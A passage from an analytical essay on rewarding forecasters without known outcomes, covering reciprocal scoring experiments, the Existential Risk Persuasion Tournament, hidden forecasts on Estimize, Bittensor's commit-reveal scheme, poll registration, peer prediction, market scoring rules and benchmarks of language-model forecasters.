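Like the private phone call in earlier examples, a useful article in a language few people read won't help a forecaster's score if she expects the other team to miss it. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

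This works for information that is only moderately hard to find. With 12 people on a team, the chance of missing the article rises to 28%. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, a team of 50 will miss it 95% of the time. Anyone who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

So the objection refutes the premise that people who do the work arrive at the same answer. Karger and colleagues themselves cite Waggoner and Chen's result that paying people for how close their answers are to each other's brings out their common knowledge. Astral Codex Ten treats the loss of secret knowledge as less of a problem, comparing it to a ban on insider trading. But that ban protects other traders, and a government that wants a good forecast has no similar reason to discard information.

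Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number and skip the work, violating the assumption that the teams do not communicate. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams. To discourage laziness, they would require visible contributions to team discussions and have outside judges award prizes for the best written explanations. The prizes may help most because they reward something other than agreement. Even with these measures, forecasters could still coordinate without contact by each looking up the same well-known estimate.

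### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked ten questions about what would happen on 30 June, including the number of COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. People gave five numbers for each question. They thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

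The researchers excluded 195 people for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing in under 15 minutes. They had randomly assigned the others to three groups, which differed in how people could win one of five $100 prizes. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for a prize based on the outcomes.

| Group | People | What the prizes rewarded | Median error score | Median time spent |
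|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The error score is the squared distance between a person's middle forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, so lower scores are better. The researchers rescaled it to give the control group an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reciprocal and Brier groups both did significantly better than the control group and did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.40).

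That does not show that the two methods are equally good. Measured by averages instead of medians, the Brier group beat the control group by 0.18 and the reciprocal group beat it by 0.12, each with a margin of error of about 0.13. Reciprocal scoring may have been as beneficial as Brier scoring, or much less so.

On a second measure, which used all five numbers, the Brier group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). But this measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, so a wide range worsens a forecaster's score even when they are right to be unsure. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so some of its lead may have come from narrower ranges rather than better judgement.

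A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict the outcomes, so the design ensured that the people being predicted were aiming at the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality. It did not test whether the panel would remain as accurate if its members were also paid to match someone else.

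The questions may also have been too easy to test the method properly. Each came with a link to historical data, and the outcome was less than four weeks away. When the obvious answer is a good one, forecasters can all settle on it and still be accurate.

### Forecasting the effects of policies

The second study did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. The teams forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first assuming no sudden change of policy and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles of them. They forecast the 2021 deaths under only some of the policies.

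The researchers asked forecasters to assume that each policy would begin immediately, with everything else unchanged. With this wording, a mask mandate is no longer a sign that deaths have been rising, so the difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of how many lives the policy would save.

People worked alone for the first four days, then could talk to their own team for the rest of the two weeks. The teams ended up ranking the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (identical rankings would give 1). Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives that year.

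Karger and colleagues take the agreement between the two teams as a sign that the method gives stable results. But some of that agreement follows from the list of policies. A ban on gatherings of more than 10 people should save at least as many lives as a ban on gatherings of more than 50, and a bundle of policies should save more than any single policy in it. The forecasters also drew on published models and news stories available to both teams, and they were paid to agree.

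Nobody could check the estimates of lives saved, so the researchers compared them with later studies of similar policies. The forecasters ranked a ban on large gatherings near the bottom, and a study of European regions also found that such restrictions were among the least effective. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers suggest this difference may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

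Even a perfect match between two teams would be weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten points out that a forecaster could find the best-known study and report its results. If both teams did this, their answers would match, but the organiser would have paid them for results he could have read himself.

The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check, and they were much too low. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the United States reported nearly 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by late September. The error for 2020 is more than twice the number of lives they expected the best bundle to save. Some of this error would cancel when we subtract one forecast from another, but a policy can also save more lives in a deadlier epidemic.

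This is what we would expect from the objection about shared bias. A forecaster who expected 379,000 deaths would probably have lost money by saying so. Karger and colleagues reply that when the others have strong records, assuming they are biased is no longer a good way to win. That may be sound advice for a forecaster, who can't easily tell which way the others will be wrong. But if the others do share a bias, it doesn't help the organiser, because their skill in earlier tournaments hasn't carried over to his question.

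We also can't tell whether reciprocal scoring improved these forecasts, because no similar group was simply asked for its beliefs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. Karger and colleagues call this minimal, but 15% of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, about the same as the largest policy effect.

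### Predicting other people's views on human extinction

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using the method for questions about threats to humanity's survival. Whenever organisers ask a question that will take decades to resolve, they would also ask each team to predict the other team's median answer, so that forecasters get feedback within days. Karger and his colleagues treat this as a "silver standard", inferior to outcomes, and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict things people can check.

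Organisers tried part of this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included 169 superforecasters and subject experts and ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The organisers wanted to test whether these skills were early signs of who makes reliable long-range forecasts. They also had little else to reward. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction itself.

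The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. People who were better at predicting the other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk, but this does not necessarily make the lower estimates more credible.

But the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose the median view is 1%, and everyone's guess of the median falls halfway between it and their own view. Someone who believes 1% guesses the median exactly, while someone who believes 11% guesses 6%. The first person looks more perceptive whatever the real risk is. If most participants had been very worried, the same habit would have made the worried ones look more perceptive.

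*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this habit. It reports that participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

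A participant who thought the chance was 50% and said so would have received a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%. But if the organisers had paid her to predict the superforecasters' answer, her best answer would have been 2.3%. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on other subjects, and that record would not have kept her from repeating their mistake on this one.

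Accuracy on the resolved questions was also little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust, since it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. This weakens the case for choosing a panel by its short-range record and then treating its long-range forecasts as a standard. The individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, so a panel that made no effort might have looked just as good on these questions.

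The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares participants by expertise and by short-range accuracy, but not by how well they predicted one another. It therefore gives no evidence that skill at predicting other forecasters is an early sign of skill at predicting the world. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years, though that is still short compared with the forecasts for 2100.

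## Hiding forecasts, checking outcomes and rewarding added information

An organiser whose questions won't resolve until 2030 can make copying harder by hiding each forecast until everyone has reported. He can also add questions that resolve soon and score forecasters on those. Where he will learn the outcome, he can pay each forecaster for the information she adds to the crowd's forecast instead of for how close her forecast is to the crowd's.

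### Forecasting without seeing the others

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings, and about a third of its forecasters are financial professionals. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used its records to compare forecasts by people who had seen others' forecasts with forecasts by people who hadn't. Each company's page showed the current consensus and the forecasts behind it, and the site logged who had opened the page. Across 2,127 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, the people who had looked were individually more accurate in 54% of cases, but the average forecast of those who hadn't looked was more accurate in 59%.

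A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. One forecaster says 114, and another privately estimates 90. If both report their own estimates, their average is 102, only 2 cents off. If the second forecaster sees the 114 and moves halfway towards it, she says 102, a much better forecast than 90. But the average of the two is now 108, because her error no longer cancels the other one. In general,

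squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

In this example, looking reduces the average squared error from 148 to 100, but it reduces the last term by more, from 144 to 36.

People may have looked because they knew little to begin with, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies and users, they hid the other users' forecasts of the coming announcement. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who could see the others, then compared the two groups' averages. Individual blind forecasts were off by about a fifth of a cent more, but their average was closer to the actual earnings for 62 of 103 announcements.

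Da and Huang give a *p*-value below 0.0001 for this result. However, if we treat each announcement as a coin toss, the chance of 62 or more wins is about 2%. That is still reasonable evidence for hiding forecasts, but much weaker than the published *p*-value would be.

In a pilot with 13 of these announcements, users entered a blind forecast, after which they could see the other forecasts and revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the improvements were only a fraction of a cent, however. The total error over the 13 companies was $2.98 a share for both averages, because the blind average was much less accurate on Gilead Sciences, which cancelled out its improvements elsewhere.

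The results convinced Estimize to start hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. For the same companies, its consensus beat the Wall Street analysts' consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time after the change. The improvement was smallest for companies with more than 30 forecasts, where it could have been due to chance. Other things may also have changed over those years, including the quality of the Wall Street forecasts.

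Hiding forecasts may also limit the influence of popular users. Da and Huang found that the users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but the consensus tended to move in their direction.

Estimize rewarded users for being more accurate than Wall Street, so they gained nothing by agreeing with one another. The experiments measured what a crowd loses when its members learn from each other's forecasts. They did not test what happens when an organiser hides the forecasts but still rewards forecasters for being close to them.

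### Why hiding does not stop guessing

A forecaster who is rewarded for being close to other forecasts can aim for the consensus without seeing it. The forecasters in Morris and Shin's model never saw one another's reports, but their reports still converged because they relied on the government's estimate.

Blind users on Estimize could still see the Wall Street consensus, which the site showed so that people with no information would have a starting point. If the site had paid users for agreeing with each other, they could have done so by submitting forecasts close to that consensus.

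Hiding forecasts stops exact copying, which gives people less reason to wait. A forecaster who wants to be accurate also has to rely more on what she knows. But an organiser can't hide the news, the betting odds or last year's result, and forecasters can often use those to predict the consensus fairly well.

### Sealed forecasts on Bittensor

Forecasters may not trust an organiser to keep their reports secret. A commit-and-reveal scheme lets them keep the secret themselves:

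1. Each forecaster adds a long random number to her forecast and runs the two together through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can practically reverse.
2. She publishes the output before the deadline.
3. After the deadline, she publishes the forecast and the random number. Anyone can run them through the formula again to check that she hasn't changed her forecast.

Without the random number, a rival could run all 101 whole percentages through the formula and see which one matched.

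Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for digital work, adopted a scheme of this kind to deal with copying. Miners do the work, and validators assess the miners and give each one a weight. The network combines these weights to decide what each miner earns. Validators earn money too, and according to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, a guide from a site that tracks the network, a validator's share rises with its "Vtrust", which depends on how well its weights agree with the consensus.

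Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the network publishes the weights so that everyone can see that the payments are fair. This also lets a validator copy the latest consensus without assessing any miners, which Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* (last updated August 2026) describes as free-riding.

New validators have an extra reason to copy. Taostats notes that some miners ignore requests from validators with little money staked on them, which makes it difficult for a newcomer to assess miners honestly. By copying, a new validator can show good returns straight away and attract backers.

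Bittensor's remedy is to hide the weights until they are stale. How well this works depends on how quickly the miners' quality changes. Suppose that honest validators' weights for a miner are typically 5 points from the truth, and that there are enough validators for the consensus to be about right. Suppose also that the miner's true quality drifts at random by about 1 point a day. After nine days, an old consensus is typically off by only 3 points, so a copier still agrees with the current consensus better than an honest validator does. The network would have to hide the weights for 25 days before copying was no better than honest work.

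A shorter delay would be enough if the miners changed faster. No practical delay would work on a part of the network where they barely change, since last month's answers would still be good. A validator could also skip the work by giving high weights to miners that everyone already knows are good. Bittensor's documentation is a good source on how the scheme is meant to work, but weak evidence of how much copying it has prevented.

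### Registering polls in advance

Pollsters publish their results one after another during a campaign, so they can't easily keep them sealed until everyone has finished. But they could commit to a method. The inquiry into the 2015 British election polls recommended this after finding more agreement among the polls than it could fully explain.

All nine firms in the industry's association ended the campaign with the Conservatives and Labour level or 1 point apart. When Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, reweighted every firm's raw data in the same way, the results ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead. The American task force found the opposite when it reweighted polls from 2024. However, the British firms may have had good reasons for their separate methods, since each could have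 chosen weights that suited how it recruited people.

Changes in the firms' methods explained little of the convergence. Five of the firms had changed their methods during the campaign, which could have been a way to herd. When Sturgis and colleagues applied the firms' earlier methods to the final data, their measure of the spread rose by less than 10%, but it would have had to double to match the spread at the start of the campaign.

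The inquiry recommended that firms register every poll with the British Polling Council, the industry association, before the interviews begin. They would state how they planned to reach people, how many they planned to interview and when, and which quotas and weighting targets they would use. An outsider could then see whether a firm had changed its weights after looking at the result, interviewed more people because the first answers seemed odd, or dropped the poll. Survation's missing poll would have shown up as a registration with no result.

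Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that registration can't stop herding. A firm could register a method that it expects to give a conventional answer, for example by weighting heavily on past vote. It could also depart from its plan and offer a plausible reason. Registration would mostly help honest firms, which could prove that they had not adjusted or withheld anything.

The British Polling Council accepted several of the inquiry's other recommendations as soon as the report came out, but said only that it would consider how to respond to this one. The London School of Economics' *Improving election polling methodologies*, an account of the inquiry's influence, describes this as postponing a response. In 2018 the council announced that it had "responded to" all the recommendations, which does not necessarily mean that it adopted them.

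### Checking some of the forecasts

An organiser who can check some outcomes can also change what he rewards, which hiding and registration don't do. Suppose he scores a randomly chosen fraction *q* of a forecaster's reports against outcomes and the rest on closeness to the consensus. This is the mixed score from earlier, with a weight of 1 − *q* on closeness. A forecaster who believes *p* and expects a consensus of *m* does best to report *qp* + (1 − *q*)*m*, so random checks reduce the distortion without removing it. Making the checked scores count more reduces it further but still doesn't remove it. With one report in ten checked, each checked score would have to count nine times as much to move her best report halfway from the expected consensus to her belief.

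He could instead pay a flat fee for the unchecked reports. She then earns nothing for being close to the consensus, and her best report is *p* however few reports he checks, but she also loses less by being careless. In the table, she believes 0.8 and expects a consensus of 0.6.

| Share of reports checked | Best report if the rest depend on closeness | Best report if the rest earn flat pay | Expected loss from saying 0.6 under flat pay |
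|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.036 |

The organiser can make up for rare checks by raising the payments in proportion. If he checks one report in ten and pays ten times as much for those, the expected loss from saying 0.6 returns to 0.04. The forecaster's income will be less predictable, though, because more of it depends on a few reports.

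In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that using peer prediction to reward unchecked reports, instead of paying a flat fee for them, can increase the number of reports the organiser has to check.

The earlier example, in which one product in ten is faulty and one box in ten is dented, shows why. Suppose the organiser can ask an expert who is always right to check some of the products. He can't simply pay raters for matching the expert, because someone who always says "no" would match 90% of the time and an honest rater only 80%. So he uses the subtraction from peer prediction. A rater gains a point if she matches the expert on the checked product, and loses a point if her report on another product matches the expert's verdict on a different one.

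An honest rater earns an average of 0.108 points per checked product (0.8 minus 0.692). A rater who always says "no", or who just reports dents, earns 0. If a test costs a rater $1 of her time and each point is worth $50, she will do the tests as long as the organiser checks at least 19% of the products, whatever the other raters do.

If he uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer-prediction rule for the unchecked products, again at $50 a point, honest raters earn 0.06 points on each, while raters who all report dents earn 0.18 and save the cost of testing. He would now have to check 61% of the products before honesty paid a group better than reporting dents. With fewer checks, honesty can still be an equilibrium, but the raters would be better off in the equilibrium where they all report dents.

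*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves the general version for every peer-prediction rule its authors knew of that works without advance knowledge of the raters' statistics. The proof assumes that raters share a low-effort signal they can coordinate on, and that the organiser doesn't mind how large the rewards are. The second assumption is sensible when the rewards are course marks or points on a website, but less so when they are cash.

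The paper also explains why a cleverer rule of this kind wouldn't solve the problem. A rule designed without advance knowledge of the statistics can't distinguish test results from dents, because both are just patterns of "yes" and "no". If it rewards one pattern more than another, then in some situation the better-rewarded pattern will come from the dents.

Some of the same researchers have used checks with a flat reward for students who graded one another's work, and report that this worked over three years in a large class. In 2015, de Alfaro and others proposed arranging students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and the organiser scores each lower layer against the one above. Honest grading in each layer then gives the layer below a reason to grade honestly, so long as the incentive at the top is strong enough and every student knows which layer they are in.

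Checks are harder to use on forecasts than on essays, because a forecaster can see that nobody will check a question about 2100 before she gets paid, whereas a student doesn't know which essays the teacher will mark. The forecaster therefore has no chance of being checked on the questions where the organiser most needs a check. Scoring her on next month's events can show whether she is skilled and careful on those, but under flat pay it gives her no direct reason to put effort into the distant questions.

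### Paying for what a forecast adds

Someone who repeats the consensus can be quite accurate without telling the organiser anything new. When he will learn the outcome, he can pay each forecaster for how much her report improves the crowd's average:

payment = (Brier score of the others' average) − (Brier score of the average including her)

Suppose nine forecasters all report 0.6. If a tenth copies them, the average stays at 0.6 and she earns nothing. If she believes 0.8, she can expect to earn something by moving the average up. But her report has only a tenth of the weight in that average, so an honest 0.8 moves it only to 0.62.

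| Her report | New average | Payment she expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.0076 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.0144 |

She would need to report 2.6 to bring the average to 0.8, but a probability can't exceed 1, so her best report is 1.0. Anyone who believes more than 0.64 also does best to report 1.0, and anyone who believes less than 0.54 does best to report 0. The organiser has removed the reward for copying, but he can no longer tell a forecaster who believes 0.7 from one who is nearly certain.

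If he only wants a good average, this exaggeration may help him, because 0.64 is closer to her belief than 0.62. It becomes dangerous when several people have the same information without realising it. If all ten forecasters have read the same article and believe 0.8, but each expects the others to say 0.6, they will all report 1.0, and the average will imply that the event is certain even though they all think it might not happen.

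### Letting a forecaster set the new estimate

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, from the early 2000s, avoids this exaggeration by letting each forecaster replace the current estimate outright. She earns the improvement in its score. His best-known version uses logarithmic scores, but the Brier score works too:

payment = (Brier score of the old estimate) − (Brier score of her new one)

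Suppose the current estimate is 0.6 and she believes 0.8. If she changes it to 0.8, she gains 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. Given her belief, her expected gain is 0.04, compared with zero if she leaves the estimate at 0.6. No other report has a higher expected gain, because the Brier score is proper and she can't change the old estimate's score.

The organiser's costs are also limited. Each forecaster starts from the previous one's report, so when the organiser adds up the payments, all the scores between the first and last reports cancel. If the first estimate is 0.5, he pays at most 0.25 in total, however many people take part. But forecasters have to be able to lose money or points, and someone who can't afford a loss may keep her information to herself.

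Hanson's market scoring rule requires people to see the current estimate, but it uses the last report as the crowd's forecast instead of averaging all the reports. The harm in the experiments on Estimize came from averaging forecasts that already contained one another. Suppose that ten people have independent estimates, each with a squared error of 1, and report in turn. Each works out the earlier estimates from the earlier reports, then reports the average of those estimates and her own. The average of the ten reports has a squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.10 if everyone had reported blind, because the early estimates influence every later report. The last report also has a squared error of 0.10, since it gives all ten estimates equal weight.

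The rule can also give people a reason to report early, whereas a deviation score encourages them to wait. Suppose two forecasters have each privately seen one flip of the coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and are estimating the chance that it favours heads. A forecaster who saw heads can expect to gain 0.09 by moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 immediately. If she lets the other forecaster report first, she can expect to gain only 0.04, because the other flip will often be heads too and the estimate will already have risen.

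Forecasters gain by waiting when two pieces of information are worth more together than separately. Suppose a rocket will launch only if it passes two independent tests, each with a 50% chance of success, and each forecaster knows the result of one test. The estimate starts at 0.25. Whatever her test showed, a forecaster who reports first expects to gain 0.0625, while one who waits for the other to report honestly expects to gain 0.125. If both wait, the estimate stays at 0.25, even though together they know whether the rocket will launch.

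### Rewarding people who are right when most are wrong

Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, propose paying people only when they are right and the majority is wrong. In their model, ordinary rewards lead too many people to follow the same evidence, and even market-like rewards leave too little variety. Paying accurate minorities keeps people using different kinds of evidence, which makes the crowd more accurate.

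For example, suppose many forecasters answer a yes/no question and each has time to study only one of three independent sources. One source is right 70% of the time, and the other two are right 65% of the time. If the organiser pays people for being right, they all study the best source, and the majority is right 70% of the time. If they instead spread out so that no source has more than half of them, the majority is right 74% of the time.

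Mann and Helbing's rule encourages forecasters to spread out across sources. When everybody studies the best source, they are always in the majority, so they are never rewarded. A forecaster who switches to another source is rewarded whenever the best source is wrong and hers is right, which happens about 20% of the time.

With real forecasters, though, the rule could attract contrarians. Once people have spread out across the sources, those who studied one of the weaker sources earn a payment on about 7% of questions. Someone who could guess the majority's answer and always said the opposite would earn one on 26%, without studying anything. Like the herding penalty for pollsters, the rule discourages agreement but doesn't test whether a person who disagrees has learned anything. Hiding the forecasts would help, except on questions where everyone can guess the popular answer.

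### Machine forecasters and the market price

Researchers who test language models as forecasters have to decide whether to show them existing human forecasts. ForecastBench, which Karger and others launched in 2024, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and public forecasting sites. It tested models on these questions with and without the current human forecast.

A model that repeats a market price of 0.6 will get the market's Brier score, which may be very good, without doing any forecasting. The score is still proper, so a model with better information could improve on the market's score by reporting its own probability. But a model that ranks high on Brier score may have only copied the price. Subtracting the market's score from the model's would give a pure copier exactly zero and show any information the model added.

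Copying the market is harder to beat when forecasts are scored against the market's own later forecast, as ForecastBench originally did for unresolved market questions. If a market already makes good use of the available information, its forecast today is the best guess of its forecast next month, so a model that can see today's forecast scores very well by repeating it. By 2025 the benchmark ranked models working without the human forecasts separately from systems that could use them.

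Human forecasts have also influenced how researchers train these models. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, trained a version of GPT-4 on examples of its own reasoning. They kept the examples whose forecasts had beaten the human crowd's, then dropped any whose forecasts differed from the crowd's by more than 0.15.

The limit was meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose the crowd's forecast was 0.6 and the event happened. Every forecast above 0.6 beat the crowd, and 0.99 beat it by more than 0.7 did, even if 0.7 was the sensible forecast at the time. A model trained on all the forecasts that beat the crowd will learn to exaggerate. With the limit, it learns only from those between 0.6 and 0.75. Unlike majority-vote training, this method uses the outcome to decide which side of the crowd's forecast was right.

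The limit also removes good forecasts when the crowd is badly wrong. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad. If that had been the crowd's forecast for a training question, the filter would have dropped every forecast above 17.3%.

Researchers can avoid rewarding imitation by training on outcomes alone. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues rewarded a model according to the Brier scores of its forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for staying close to the crowd's forecast, but it can learn only from questions that have already resolved.
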